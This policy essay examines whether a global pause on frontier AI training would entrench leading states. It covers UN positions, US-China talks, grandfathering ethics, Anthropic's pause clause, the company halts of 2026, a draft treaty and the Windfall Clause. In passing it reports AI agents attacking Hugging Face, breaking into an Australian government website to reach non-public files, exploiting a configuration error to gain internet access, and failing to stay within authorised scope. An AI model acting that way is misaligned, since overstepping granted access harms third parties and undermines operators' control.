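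In these remarks, both ministers asked for rules and a part in writing them, but neither endorsed a freeze. The French position is also a little awkward at home, because Mistral, the country's leading AI company, is telling everybody not to slow development. A framework on testing and incident reports would let the French government support safety without asking Mistral to stop training.

The two leading powers disagreed about whether the UN should have such a role. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026)). He wanted bodies like the Council to share best practices to help each country build its own expertise. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called for closer international cooperation and asked countries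 to "attach equal importance to development and security" (The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). The day before, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had asked for a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight" (The Journal's *'We will slow down as much as necessary'*).

France and Britain have permanent seats and vetoes on the UN Security Council. India, Brazil, the Gulf states and every African country have neither, and they have mostly spoken about access to AI. In the General Assembly that month, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The UN's account listed equitable access among the main themes.

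Older declarations show what many of these governments want. The Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, met with China in Havana in 2023 and rejected technological monopolies that hold such countries back. At their 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, the BRICS governments, including those of Brazil, India, South Africa, Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates, asked for AI governance centred on the UN and for wider access and training in developing countries. Both texts predate the slowdown proposals of 2026, so they are a poor guide to how any of these countries would vote on a pause, but they suggest that a proposal to restrict the technology without offering access would start with little support.

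China has been courting the countries of the Global South. Its representative told a UN meeting in Geneva in July that it was helping other countries share the benefits of AI, and Xi Jinping has called for a governance framework among Global South countries. The People's Daily commentary warned that the gap in data centres and talent between North and South may widen without intervention. The concern is real, and raising it is also good diplomacy. A country such as Brazil has reasons to agree with China about American dominance, but a freeze would leave it behind both China and the United States.

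Trailing states' interests also differ. The United Arab Emirates backs Bellamy's institute, so a training ban would deprive it of a real chance to catch up. A country with no large laboratory has no such chance in the next few years, and it might gain from a pause because it already bears some of the risk of the race. According to The Indian Express, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese disclosed on the day of the Council meeting that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and reached non-public files. Australia had no say over the test or training run that produced that agent, and it would have lost little from slower progress in San Francisco.

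### Models that foreigners cannot use

Release holds and licences matter more than limits on training for countries that buy AI from abroad. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a de facto licensing system in which American officials use export controls to decide which models are available to the general public, to approved users only, or to nobody. MacCarthy writes that China is moving the same way by requiring its most capable models to be closed and limiting them to approved users.

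If a licence lets American banks use the newest model to find holes in their software but excludes a Brazilian bank, the American banks will fix their systems first, and criminals will look for easier targets. The Brazilian bank's disadvantage comes entirely from the licence, so it would exist even if the United States and Brazil had agreed to the same limits on training.

The bank could turn to a Chinese open-weight model, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Delangue told the Security Council that his company chose that model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. Even American companies depend on such models. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of enterprise use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. If China also closed its best models, the bank would have to use older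 ones or ask one of two governments for permission.

Amodei has suggested that developing countries in Africa should receive AI infrastructure while the United States keeps critical technology from authoritarian governments (The News International's *Anthropic CEO urges US to block AI chip sales to China*). This would let some countries use advanced AI, but the US government would decide which governments qualify, and some African governments are authoritarian.

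### A settlement between two powers

Susan Rice, national security adviser to President Obama, has proposed a freeze between the United States and China. A two-sided deal is attractive because two governments can agree faster than 193, and these two have jurisdiction over nearly all the leading developers. Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk* calls them "the world's only AI superpowers" and says they must deal with each other directly.

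The United States and China have been slow to reach even small agreements on AI. The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, without significant results. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A Mint columnist writes that this statement took more than a year to negotiate.

Before Trump and Xi met on 24 September 2026, the two sides had discussed a notification system for AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The day after the summit, Washington announced an incident channel and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Americans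 call the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and China's statement calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. In early October the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, described the result as a narrow deal on AI incidents. The deal does not limit anyone's training or freeze any AI development.

Third countries fear what a dialogue between the United States and China could lead to, although in theory a freeze between only those two would help everyone else. Suppose American models score 100, Chinese models 90 and French models 75, and the United States and China agree to stop training. France hasn't signed the agreement, so its companies can keep training until they overtake both.

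The two powers would probably not allow a French model at 110, because it would defeat the purpose of their freeze, whether they had agreed to freeze for safety or for advantage. They could cut off chips, since American companies design most of those France would need, close their cloud services to French developers, or threaten trade sanctions. France would then face a limit it had no part in negotiating, at a level 25 points below the leader's.

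Even proposals that mean to include other countries often begin without them. *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which Sinocism newsletter writer Bill Bishop drafted with an AI model, suggests quarterly meetings between the two governments and "eventual multilateralization of successful norms". Starting small is sensible if the alternative is no talks, but by the time other countries joined, the two powers would have settled the definitions, the thresholds and perhaps the chip rules, which determine who can catch up. Similar complaints recur in the history of arms control and environmental treaties.

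### The moral argument

Most of these objections appeal to an idea of fairness that their authors rarely spell out. A freeze amounts to grandfathering: those who already have something may keep it, and a new rule denies it to everyone else. The argument can take this form:

1. Today's ranking of states in AI owes much to advantages, such as wealth, established chip industries and earlier access to talent, that trailing states had no fair chance to match.
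2. A plain freeze lets each state keep its present capability and forbids trailing states to build what the leaders already have.
3. It is unjust to turn an unearned advantage into a protected one, unless those who lose by it receive compensation or no fairer rule would do the job.
4. A plain freeze offers no compensation, and a fairer rule is available.
5. A plain freeze is therefore unjust to trailing states.

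The first premise is weaker than it looks. The leading states were rich and well connected, but their companies also took large risks on research that others could have funded but didn't. France, for example, had excellent mathematicians and enough money. The premise fits Ethiopia much better than France. It also fits China, partly because the United States has deliberately held China back.

Philosophers have examined a similar argument about greenhouse gases. If the world caps emissions, someone has to divide the remaining allowance among countries. Grandfathering gives larger shares to countries that already emit more, which many philosophers find plainly unfair.

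In *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (2011), Luc Bovens defends basing countries' emission rights on their past emissions. He starts from John Locke's theory that a person who works unowned land may come to own it if enough equally good land remains for others. Industrial countries emitted greenhouse gases when the atmosphere seemed to have plenty of room for them, and people built homes and factories and made plans that depended on those emissions. Bovens argues that once the room runs short, existing emitters have some claim to continue, though other moral considerations limit that claim.

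Applied to AI, Locke's reasoning supports only the part of a freeze that lets American companies keep the models they have already trained. Training those models did not use up anyone else's ability to train their own, apart from some competition for chips and electricity. But the reasoning gives the companies no right to stop others from doing the same. Before a freeze, a latecomer could still build an equally good model if it found the means. A freeze takes that opportunity away, and so breaks the condition that makes the leaders' ownership fair.

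Carl Knight's *What Is Grandfathering?* (2013) defines grandfathering more exactly, as the view that past emissions increase an emitter's entitlement to future ones. Knight thinks a moderate version, in which past emissions count alongside basic needs and ability to pay, is defensible because of its consequences. *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering* (2014) develops one of his reasons, that people in high-emitting countries usually lose more by cutting their emissions to a given level. For example, a family with an oil boiler and a 40-mile commute loses more from a tight quota than a family that never had either.

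Knight gives a good reason to treat high emitters leniently, but it has little force in a freeze on training. American hospitals and companies could keep using the models they rely on, and the leader would give up only improvements it does not yet have. Knight's reasoning would matter more if a treaty required countries to switch off existing models, because countries that had built their services around those models would suffer most.

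Emissions and AI also differ in a way that helps the defenders of a freeze. Climate damage depends on total emissions, so dividing a cap more equally, for example by moving a tonne from Germany to India, leaves the damage unchanged. AI risk, however, may depend on how many developers there are. Ten laboratories at the frontier have more chances than two to lose control of a model or have one stolen, even if none is more capable than today's leaders. Helping eight more laboratories reach the frontier might therefore make everyone less safe. This weakens the fourth premise, because the fairer rule might not limit the risk.

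AI also differs from carbon emissions in a way that weakens the leaders' case. Under a fixed carbon budget, one country's emissions leave less for others, but a model can serve users in every country at once. Leaders who insist that safety requires few developers could still share access to the models those developers build. The danger of having many laboratories is a reason to limit who trains frontier models, but it doesn't justify denying a Brazilian bank the use of a safe one.

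Whether a pause locks in the leading states also depends on what would happen without one. If Huawei's share of computing capacity does halve between 2026 and 2027, continued racing would leave China further behind in chips, and countries with no chip industry even further behind. A freeze on both training and chip purchases could then leave trailing states closer to the leaders than a race would. That would give them a reason to sign, even if they could still object that the terms are unfair.

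The harm to trailing states also depends on how long the freeze lasts. A six-month freeze would deny India little that it could have gained in that time. A freeze that lasts ten years, or that ends only when the leading states agree it is safe to continue, would determine which countries have the technology for much of a generation. Trailing states would then need either a fixed end date or a vote on when to lift the freeze.

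## The case that a pause gives the leaders' advantage away

Many American opponents of a slowdown expect that if the leader stops, its followers will catch up and pass it. Trailing companies and states fear instead that a pause would freeze today's ranking.

President Trump made this case on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's first essay, when reporters asked whether AI needed stricter rules or a slower pace. He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). He said government "can put guardrails" on the technology. But he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for predicting things he said would not happen, as Duster reported in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He also argued that winning would help deal with the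 risks, according to *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, writes that Trump treats leadership in AI as central to the rivalry with China, and that he and his allies dismiss the industry's warnings as overblown or self-serving.

His argument relies heavily on the word "wins". Losing even three months could be disastrous if the first country to reach some level of AI gains a permanent advantage, but otherwise a country may be able to make up the lost time.

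### A lead as time to spend

The pause letter of March 2023 drew the same objection. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Newsweek that China would not slow its commercial or military work. Sultan Meghji, a professor at Duke University, said an American pause would "absolutely" give China an advantage. Wendell Wallach of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, disagreed. He thought an American pause could strengthen people in China with similar worries, and that China might then impose its own halt. These predictions were not tested because nobody paused.

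Later that year the blogger Scott Alexander summarised a debate about pausing among people who all considered AI dangerous. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, he called one objection "burning timeline in a race". If America pauses for six months and China doesn't, America ends the pause where it began and China is six months closer. The same thing can happen between companies, and those that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so an unenforced pause shifts the advantage to careless developers.

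Alexander also described a "surgical pause", which accepts this objection and keeps the pause shorter than the leader's lead. If the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind, the West can stop for slightly less than two years to work on safety and still get there first. Nobody knows exactly how large the lead is or when dangerous AI is about to arrive, so supporters advise caution about both. If the lead is six or seven months, as ChinaTalk estimates, the United States could pause for perhaps five.

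A six-month pause could leave the leader more than six months worse off. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the same debate, expected the least cautious researchers to join laboratories in countries that had not paused, often remotely. She also expected governments in those countries to encourage investment while they had the chance.

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, argues for a larger American lead over China. Anthropic reasons that when rivals are close, companies feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A large lead would relieve both pressures. In the scenario Anthropic favours, Chinese developers would not match the best American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic also thinks China would be more willing to cooperate on safety if America were well ahead.

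The paper does not propose using this lead for a pause, but a country 18 months ahead could stop for six months and still be a year ahead, while the same pause would use up a six-month lead. Anthropic's call in May for a longer lead and Amodei's call in September for a slower pace are therefore easier to reconcile than they look, though Chinese officials have good reason to dislike the combination.

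Anthropic disagrees with Trump about whether the AI race has a finish line. Its paper describes an "ongoing contest for advantage" in which no side conclusively wins, which should make losing a few months less serious. But the paper also argues that leads compound, because a developer with more chips can run more experiments, find better methods and use its models to build their successors. If so, the leader would have trouble recovering what it lost during a pause. The difficulty would depend on what share of the research AI is doing by then, and the companies that publish figures on that share mostly measure it themselves.

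### Anthropic's pause clause

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, to include the argument that a pause gives away the leaders' advantage. Earlier versions committed the company to pause training if its safety work fell behind its models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original sentence, under which the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case, with no exception for what competitors are doing.

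Version 3.0 does. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. It will then delay for as long as it takes to make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead".
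- **Its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

"Highly capable" means, roughly, able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Neither promise commits Anthropic to stop in a close race where at least one rival has weak safeguards. That is the most likely situation as long as American laboratories are only a few months apart.

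Anthropic's reason is close to Alexander's objection. It says that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports a second reason. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

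Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he admits that people could easily have thought it had committed to pausing even if others did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic could have written a conditional promise as one from the start, and called the change "massive". The wording that PC Gamer quotes gives this objection some support.

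Pausing also erodes the lead that the new clause depends on. If Anthropic is eight months ahead and stops while its rivals continue at their usual speed, it will be only three months ahead after five months. If it no longer considers that lead significant, the promise lapses, whether or not the safety work is finished. This is Alexander's surgical pause, except that the company decides what counts as a significant lead and gives no number.

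In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it may pause whenever it thinks appropriate, even if it hasn't promised to. The delay of at least six weeks it announced in November came when other companies' models were close to its own, so fear of losing a lead doesn't always stop a leader from pausing.

### Followers who ask for a pause

If a pause takes away the leaders' advantage, those behind them have a motive to call for one. Meghji told Newsweek in 2023 that he questioned the motives of "more than a few" people who had signed the letter, because they had been losing out on the excitement over AI.

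Elon Musk fits that suspicion best. When he signed the letter in March 2023, he had already registered an AI company, X.AI, in Nevada on 9 March. The Wall Street Journal reported the registration in April, and he announced the company as xAI in July. Under the letter's terms, his company could have spent six months hiring, buying chips and training models up to GPT-4's level, while OpenAI paused training of anything more powerful.

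The dates show that Musk stood to gain, but not that he signed for that reason. He had warned about AI for years, and many of the other signatories were academics with no company to build. Anews reports that he also supported a more controlled pace in September 2026. By then he had a large AI business of his own that would have to slow down.

In 2023, critics accused a follower of wanting to catch up, and in 2026 they accused the leaders of wanting to stay ahead. Both suspicions can be reasonable, because a ceiling, unlike a general freeze on training, leaves newcomers room to grow.

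### What the halts of 2026 can show

Several leading companies did stop some of their work in 2026, which looks like a chance to test the prediction.

OpenAI halted first, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. For two weeks it stopped the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise, for several weeks that summer.

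OpenAI stopped again in September, this time pausing training of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Press Trust of India dates the incident to 20 September, so the halt lasted eleven days at most. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

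In September, the month of its second halt, OpenAI fell from a tie for first place with Anthropic to 5 points behind it on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, compiles the index from the results of many tests. On version 4.3, introduced on 7 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53. By the end of the month, Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 58.

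But OpenAI's halt can hardly have caused the gap. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident, and OpenAI would have been 5 points behind that day whether or not it was training. Anthropic had also just paused part of its own training.

No single version of the index covers the whole period. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests on 27 October, which cut Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra from 5 points to 1, with scores of 58 and 57 on the new version (version 5). The revision also widened the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. Anyone who compared September with October without noticing the change would conclude that OpenAI had nearly caught up after its halts and that the open-weight developers had fallen far behind.

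The companies' order is a little easier to follow than their scores. On 24 July, before the halts, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* ranked two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In October Anthropic was still first and OpenAI second, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon eight points behind the leader. Google then took the lead with Gemini 4 Carbon, and Anthropic took it back with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Fable 5.2 was released on 9 November, so that score is probably on version 5 too.

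OpenAI looks weaker on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Google held the top three places on the overall board for 23–29 November, and OpenAI had no model in the top ten, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, had first appeared on Arena's web-development board a week earlier. It scored 1761 there and GPT-6 Astra scored 1764, a difference well within the margin of error.

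Supporters of the lost-lead argument could reasonably point out that OpenAI shelved one flagship and that users liked the next one no better than the model from September. But Arena measures users' preferences, not ability, and a model with tighter safeguards may please users less without being weaker. OpenAI may also have stronger models that it hasn't released, as GPT-6.1 Astra shows.

The halts were also too short for their effects to show up in these tables. A company that gains 10 points in six months would lose less than 1 point from a two-week halt, and Artificial Analysis reports headline scores in whole points. Models released in September and October had probably finished most of their training before the halts began, so any damage would appear later. The companies that stopped were not a random sample either. OpenAI stopped because its agents were capable enough to break into other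 people's systems, which is more likely to happen at a leading company than at a trailing one.

Amodei said that Anthropic had probably lost much of its lead by holding back Mythos, which is better evidence that stopping sets a company back. He was defending the company's record, so he had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large. Still, the hold lasted about four months, which, unlike eleven days, is long enough to matter between companies this close together.

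### If both sides stop

Supporters of a pause reply that the lost-lead argument is about one side stopping while the other carries on. If the United States and China both stop, neither gains on the other. Alexander's example and the objections from Allen and Meghji are all about a one-sided pause.

The reply does not cover the second step of Amodei's plan, which could slow American companies before China had agreed to anything. In September, Trump was asked about slowing the American industry, so his answer is a fair objection to that step, though it has little bearing on a treaty.

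A treaty brings the problem of cheating. Take an American leader at 100 on a capability index and a Chinese follower at 90, both of which would normally gain 20 points a year. China is six months behind. Both agree to a training ban, and China secretly continues at a quarter of its usual speed, because it has to hide its data centres and use fewer chips. It gains 5 points a year and needs two years to draw level. At half speed it needs one. In general, the time a cheat needs is the lead in months divided by the fraction of normal speed it can keep up in secret:

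time to draw level = lead ÷ secret speed

If inspectors discover the cheating sooner than that, the United States can restart while it is still ahead. A large lead therefore gives inspectors more time to catch cheating, so the leader can accept a treaty with imperfect inspections.

China, as the follower, has no such margin. If an American company cheats by continuing at a quarter of its normal speed for two years, it reaches 110 while China waits at 90, and China's lag grows from six months to a year. China therefore has at least as much reason as the United States to fear losing ground to a cheat, and it would need stricter inspections to be equally safe.

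Public announcements would not be enough for either side. OpenAI restarted its training on 1 October and announced it on 23 October. A rival that had stopped at the same time and relied on OpenAI's statements would have lost three weeks without knowing it. Such a delay is harmless between companies that never agreed to stop together, but under a treaty it would give a head start to whoever resumed first.

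Cheating also gets easier the longer a ban lasts. Alexander notes that training methods become more efficient and computers become cheaper, so a secret project needs less equipment each year. Belrose expected illegal laboratories to rent hardware in countries outside the agreement. If AI does much of the research, each secret gain would also speed up the next, and the formula above would overestimate how long the cheat needs. A cheat working at quarter speed would gain only 2.5 points in six months, which leaves most of the American lead intact, but it would gain 50 points in ten years even if it never sped up.

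## The case that a pause can include sharing and catch-up terms

A country's temptation to cheat on a pause depends on how much the winner of the race would keep for itself. If a country would still get the medicines, the software and some of the income after coming second, it has less to gain by racing on in secret. Some advocates of a pause would therefore require sharing in the agreement, or let trailing countries close part of the gap while the leaders wait. Some also think racing concentrates power more than pausing does, and so disagree with critics who warn that a pause would lock in the leaders' advantage.

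### The fear that racing concentrates power

Worry about concentrated power was one reason people supported a pause. In *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the 2023 pause letter why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories.

Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia who works on neuroethics, said that "the power on the planet is being concentrated in very few companies". He thought those companies were close to outgrowing the largest nation states. Alan Winfield objected that companies were making vast sums from publicly funded research and that nobody was distributing the wealth. Alejandro Bernardin, a researcher at a computational biology laboratory in Santiago, feared that one big company would end up with all the power, jobs and money.

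All of them had signed the letter and then chosen to answer an email about it, a source of bias that Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge. The signatories were also describing the course AI was already on, so even if they were right that AI concentrates power, they could be wrong that a pause would spread it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if development continues as it is, a private company will probably build superintelligence first, with little public oversight. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. If the company can also control it, perhaps one to ten people would command unrivalled economic and military power. A pause would give governments time to build institutions that could prevent this concentration of power.

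The argument depends on the AI race having a winner. A trailing country that agrees with Trump that someone will win has good reason to want a pause. But if the race has no end and followers copy each advance within months, racing may spread power more widely than pausing would.

In an earlier paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, two of the same researchers (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rated several possible courses for risks including "bad lock-in", such as a stable worldwide authoritarian regime. They rated this risk high for a race led by the US government, and medium for both an internationally coordinated halt and lightly regulated competition between private companies, which is roughly the present arrangement.

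On those ratings, a halt is no better than the present arrangement at preventing lock-in. But Barnett and Scher do not expect the present arrangement to last, because governments will want more control as AI becomes important to their armed forces. The claim that racing concentrates power is therefore stronger as a forecast of where private competition leads than as a description of the market in which Mistral and Cohere compete today.

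### What a draft treaty offers followers

Governments could also negotiate a pause that sets out who has to stop, who may catch up and what the leaders owe everyone else. It is easier to judge how far a pause can help followers from an actual text, and the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is unusually detailed. MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

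MIRI's draft borrows from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, whose preamble affirms that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all members. An earlier draft moratorium, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also borrowed from that treaty. MIRI's version would start with the United States and China, which would form an Executive Council. A technical body under the Council would track chips and inspect data centres. Other countries could join the agreement, and the Council could add some of them as its own members.

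The table sets out what the draft gives three groups of countries. It draws on the articles themselves and on MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

| Term | United States and China | Other members | Countries outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is frozen | No new training above 10²⁴ operations; existing models keep running | The same | No duty to stop, but members may impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use force against work on superintelligence |
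| Who may catch up | Each can block the other's training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ | May train up to 10²⁴, with American and Chinese approval above 10²² | No route to catching up |
| What is shared | AI chips, with approval presumed | AI chips, with approval presumed; no income-sharing term | Approval of chip sales presumed denied; renting monitored chips remains possible |
| Who pays | Council members fund the regular budget | Nothing towards the regular budget; no term for compensation | Nothing |
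| Who verifies | The technical body, plus each country's own inspectors and intelligence agencies | May ask for short-notice inspections | Members' intelligence agencies watch them |
| How it ends | Both must agree to any amendment; either may leave with 12 months' notice | May leave with 12 months' notice; no vote on amendments | Does not apply |

The pause itself bans training runs above a low limit, about 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024, took about three times that many. Today's leading models take about 10²⁷, if Hot Air's estimate is right. A country with no frontier model could therefore train one with at most about a thousandth of the computation used for the models that American companies would still be selling.

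Better training methods would normally narrow that gap somewhat. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years, and every member could then do it legally. But the draft restricts research into more efficient training, because such progress would eventually make the limit useless. That restriction also removes the followers' most promising legal way to catch up.

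China would do better on chips. Members may buy AI chips from one another, with approval presumed, which would reverse much of America's present policy towards China. That partly answers Lizzi Lee's question about how the two countries could cooperate on safety while one restricts the other's compute.

Chipmaking equipment is different because each sale needs the agreement of the whole Council, so the United States could veto sales to China. Scher and colleagues explain that a country might otherwise join, build up a chip industry with imported machines, and then leave. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, but a factory can keep producing them for much longer. The draft also restricts research into better chips. China could buy more computing power under these terms, but it would still depend on foreign suppliers for the most advanced chips.

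American opponents would dislike the draft for other reasons. The drafters list the loss of the US technological lead among the draft's costs. American companies would keep the best models at first, but they could not train better ones, and they would sell chips to their main rival.

For most other countries, the draft's main benefit is that members may own and make AI chips under supervision and keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues count this as an incentive to join, and also suggest attracting members with security and access to AI infrastructure. But none of the fifteen articles, as MIRI summarises them, requires a company to offer its model to foreigners at a fair price or a leading country to compensate anyone for stopping.

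A government that wanted a stronger catch-up term could add one without rewriting the whole text. The technical body can already authorise larger training runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medicine. Negotiators could extend this exception to allow each country that has never trained a large model, say, one inspected run at the scale of DeepSeek-V3. The extra danger would probably be small, because anyone can already download models of about that size. One such run would still leave those countries far behind the frontier.

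Followers could also share in building the most advanced models. Scher and colleagues mention the Multinational AGI Consortium, a 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, as one of several plans for a joint global AI project. Their own draft leaves such a project for later, as one possible condition for lifting the ban. India might send engineers to a joint laboratory even if it could not afford one of its own. How much this helped India would depend on who controlled the laboratory and whether Indian engineers could use at home what they learned there.

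### The Windfall Clause

The best-known plan for sharing income from AI is *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), which is unrelated to a pause. It proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits too large to earn without a breakthrough that transforms the economy.

The promise works like an income tax, except that its brackets are set as shares of the world's total economic output. A company pays each bracket's rate only on the profit within that bracket.

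| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It gives away 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

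Such a promise is cheap when a company makes it early. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of ever earning that much. After discounting future payments at 10% a year, they put the expected cost at about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. If the chance were 20%, the same calculation would give about $13 billion. A company that already expects to earn that much would therefore give up much more by signing.

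The clause could send money across borders, which most taxes do not. But companies might avoid paying through contractual loopholes or accounting, or break their promise. O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting could solve part of this problem. They also accept that taxation might be better overall, but a company can make a promise without waiting for a political majority.

As written, the clause would do little for followers during a pause, because it pays out only after a breakthrough, which a pause is meant to delay. Suppose world output is $120 trillion and the leading company makes $150 billion a year from its existing models. It would owe 1% of the $30 billion above the first bracket, or $300 million. That donation would be useful but tiny compared with the cost of giving up a national AI industry.

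Negotiators could keep the rising brackets but start them much lower during the pause, for example at $10 billion of annual profit. They would also have to decide who receives the money. O'Keefe and colleagues want it to benefit humanity broadly, so more of it might go to workers who lose their jobs than to the French or Emirati laboratories that had to stop training.

### How sharing changes the incentive to race

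Sharing may also make a pause easier to agree on. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when stopping serves a country's own interests. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.

The game has two players, a leading state and a trailing one. Each chooses either to race towards superintelligence or to pause until it can build superintelligence safely. If both pause, one of them still wins eventually, but its superintelligence is safe. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

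A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. The loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if *W* is 1 and 0.3 if *W* is 0.7. Each state loses *C* in a catastrophe. A *C* of 2 means each considers losing control of AI twice as bad as winning safely is good.

Two equally capable states each have a 50% chance of winning if both race or both pause. If only one races, it moves faster, and its chance rises to about 82% with the values in the paper's main example.

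The game has four possible outcomes, depending mainly on *C*, *W* and the gap between the states:

- **Safe harmony.** Both states pause, because each fears catastrophe enough to stop whatever the other does.
- **Trust.** Each will pause if the other does, but each will race if it expects the other to race.
- **Subversion.** The leader pauses, and the follower races to overtake it.
- **Preemption.** Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than it fears catastrophe.

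A sharing term can move the game from preemption to trust. Suppose the states are equally capable and *C* is 1.2. Without sharing, *W* is 1.

If both states pause, each has an even chance of getting 1 or nothing, which is worth 0.50. If one cheats, it wins 82% of the time, but the risk of catastrophe reduces the value of each win to 0.85 − (0.15 × 1.2), or 0.67. Cheating is worth about 0.55, which is more than 0.50, so both states have a reason to race.

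Now suppose the two states agree that the winner will give the loser access to its AI, and this access is worth 0.3 to the loser. *W* falls to 0.7. Pausing together is now worth 0.65, because even the loser gets something. The value of cheating rises only to about 0.60, since a cheat usually wins and rarely needs the loser's share, so neither state gains by cheating.

The same reasoning gives the lowest *C* at which a state will keep to a mutual pause:

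*C* = (*W* ÷ 0.15) × 0.78 × (the rival's chance of winning if both pause) − 1

The 0.78 comes from the speed advantage of racing in the paper's main example. The next table shows the formula's results for equal rivals and for a leader with a 73% chance of winning if both pause.

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Either of two equal rivals | A clear leader | Its follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no sharing) | 1.59 | 0.39 | 2.79 |
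| 0.7 (some sharing) | 0.81 | Keeps to the pause at any cost of catastrophe | 1.65 |

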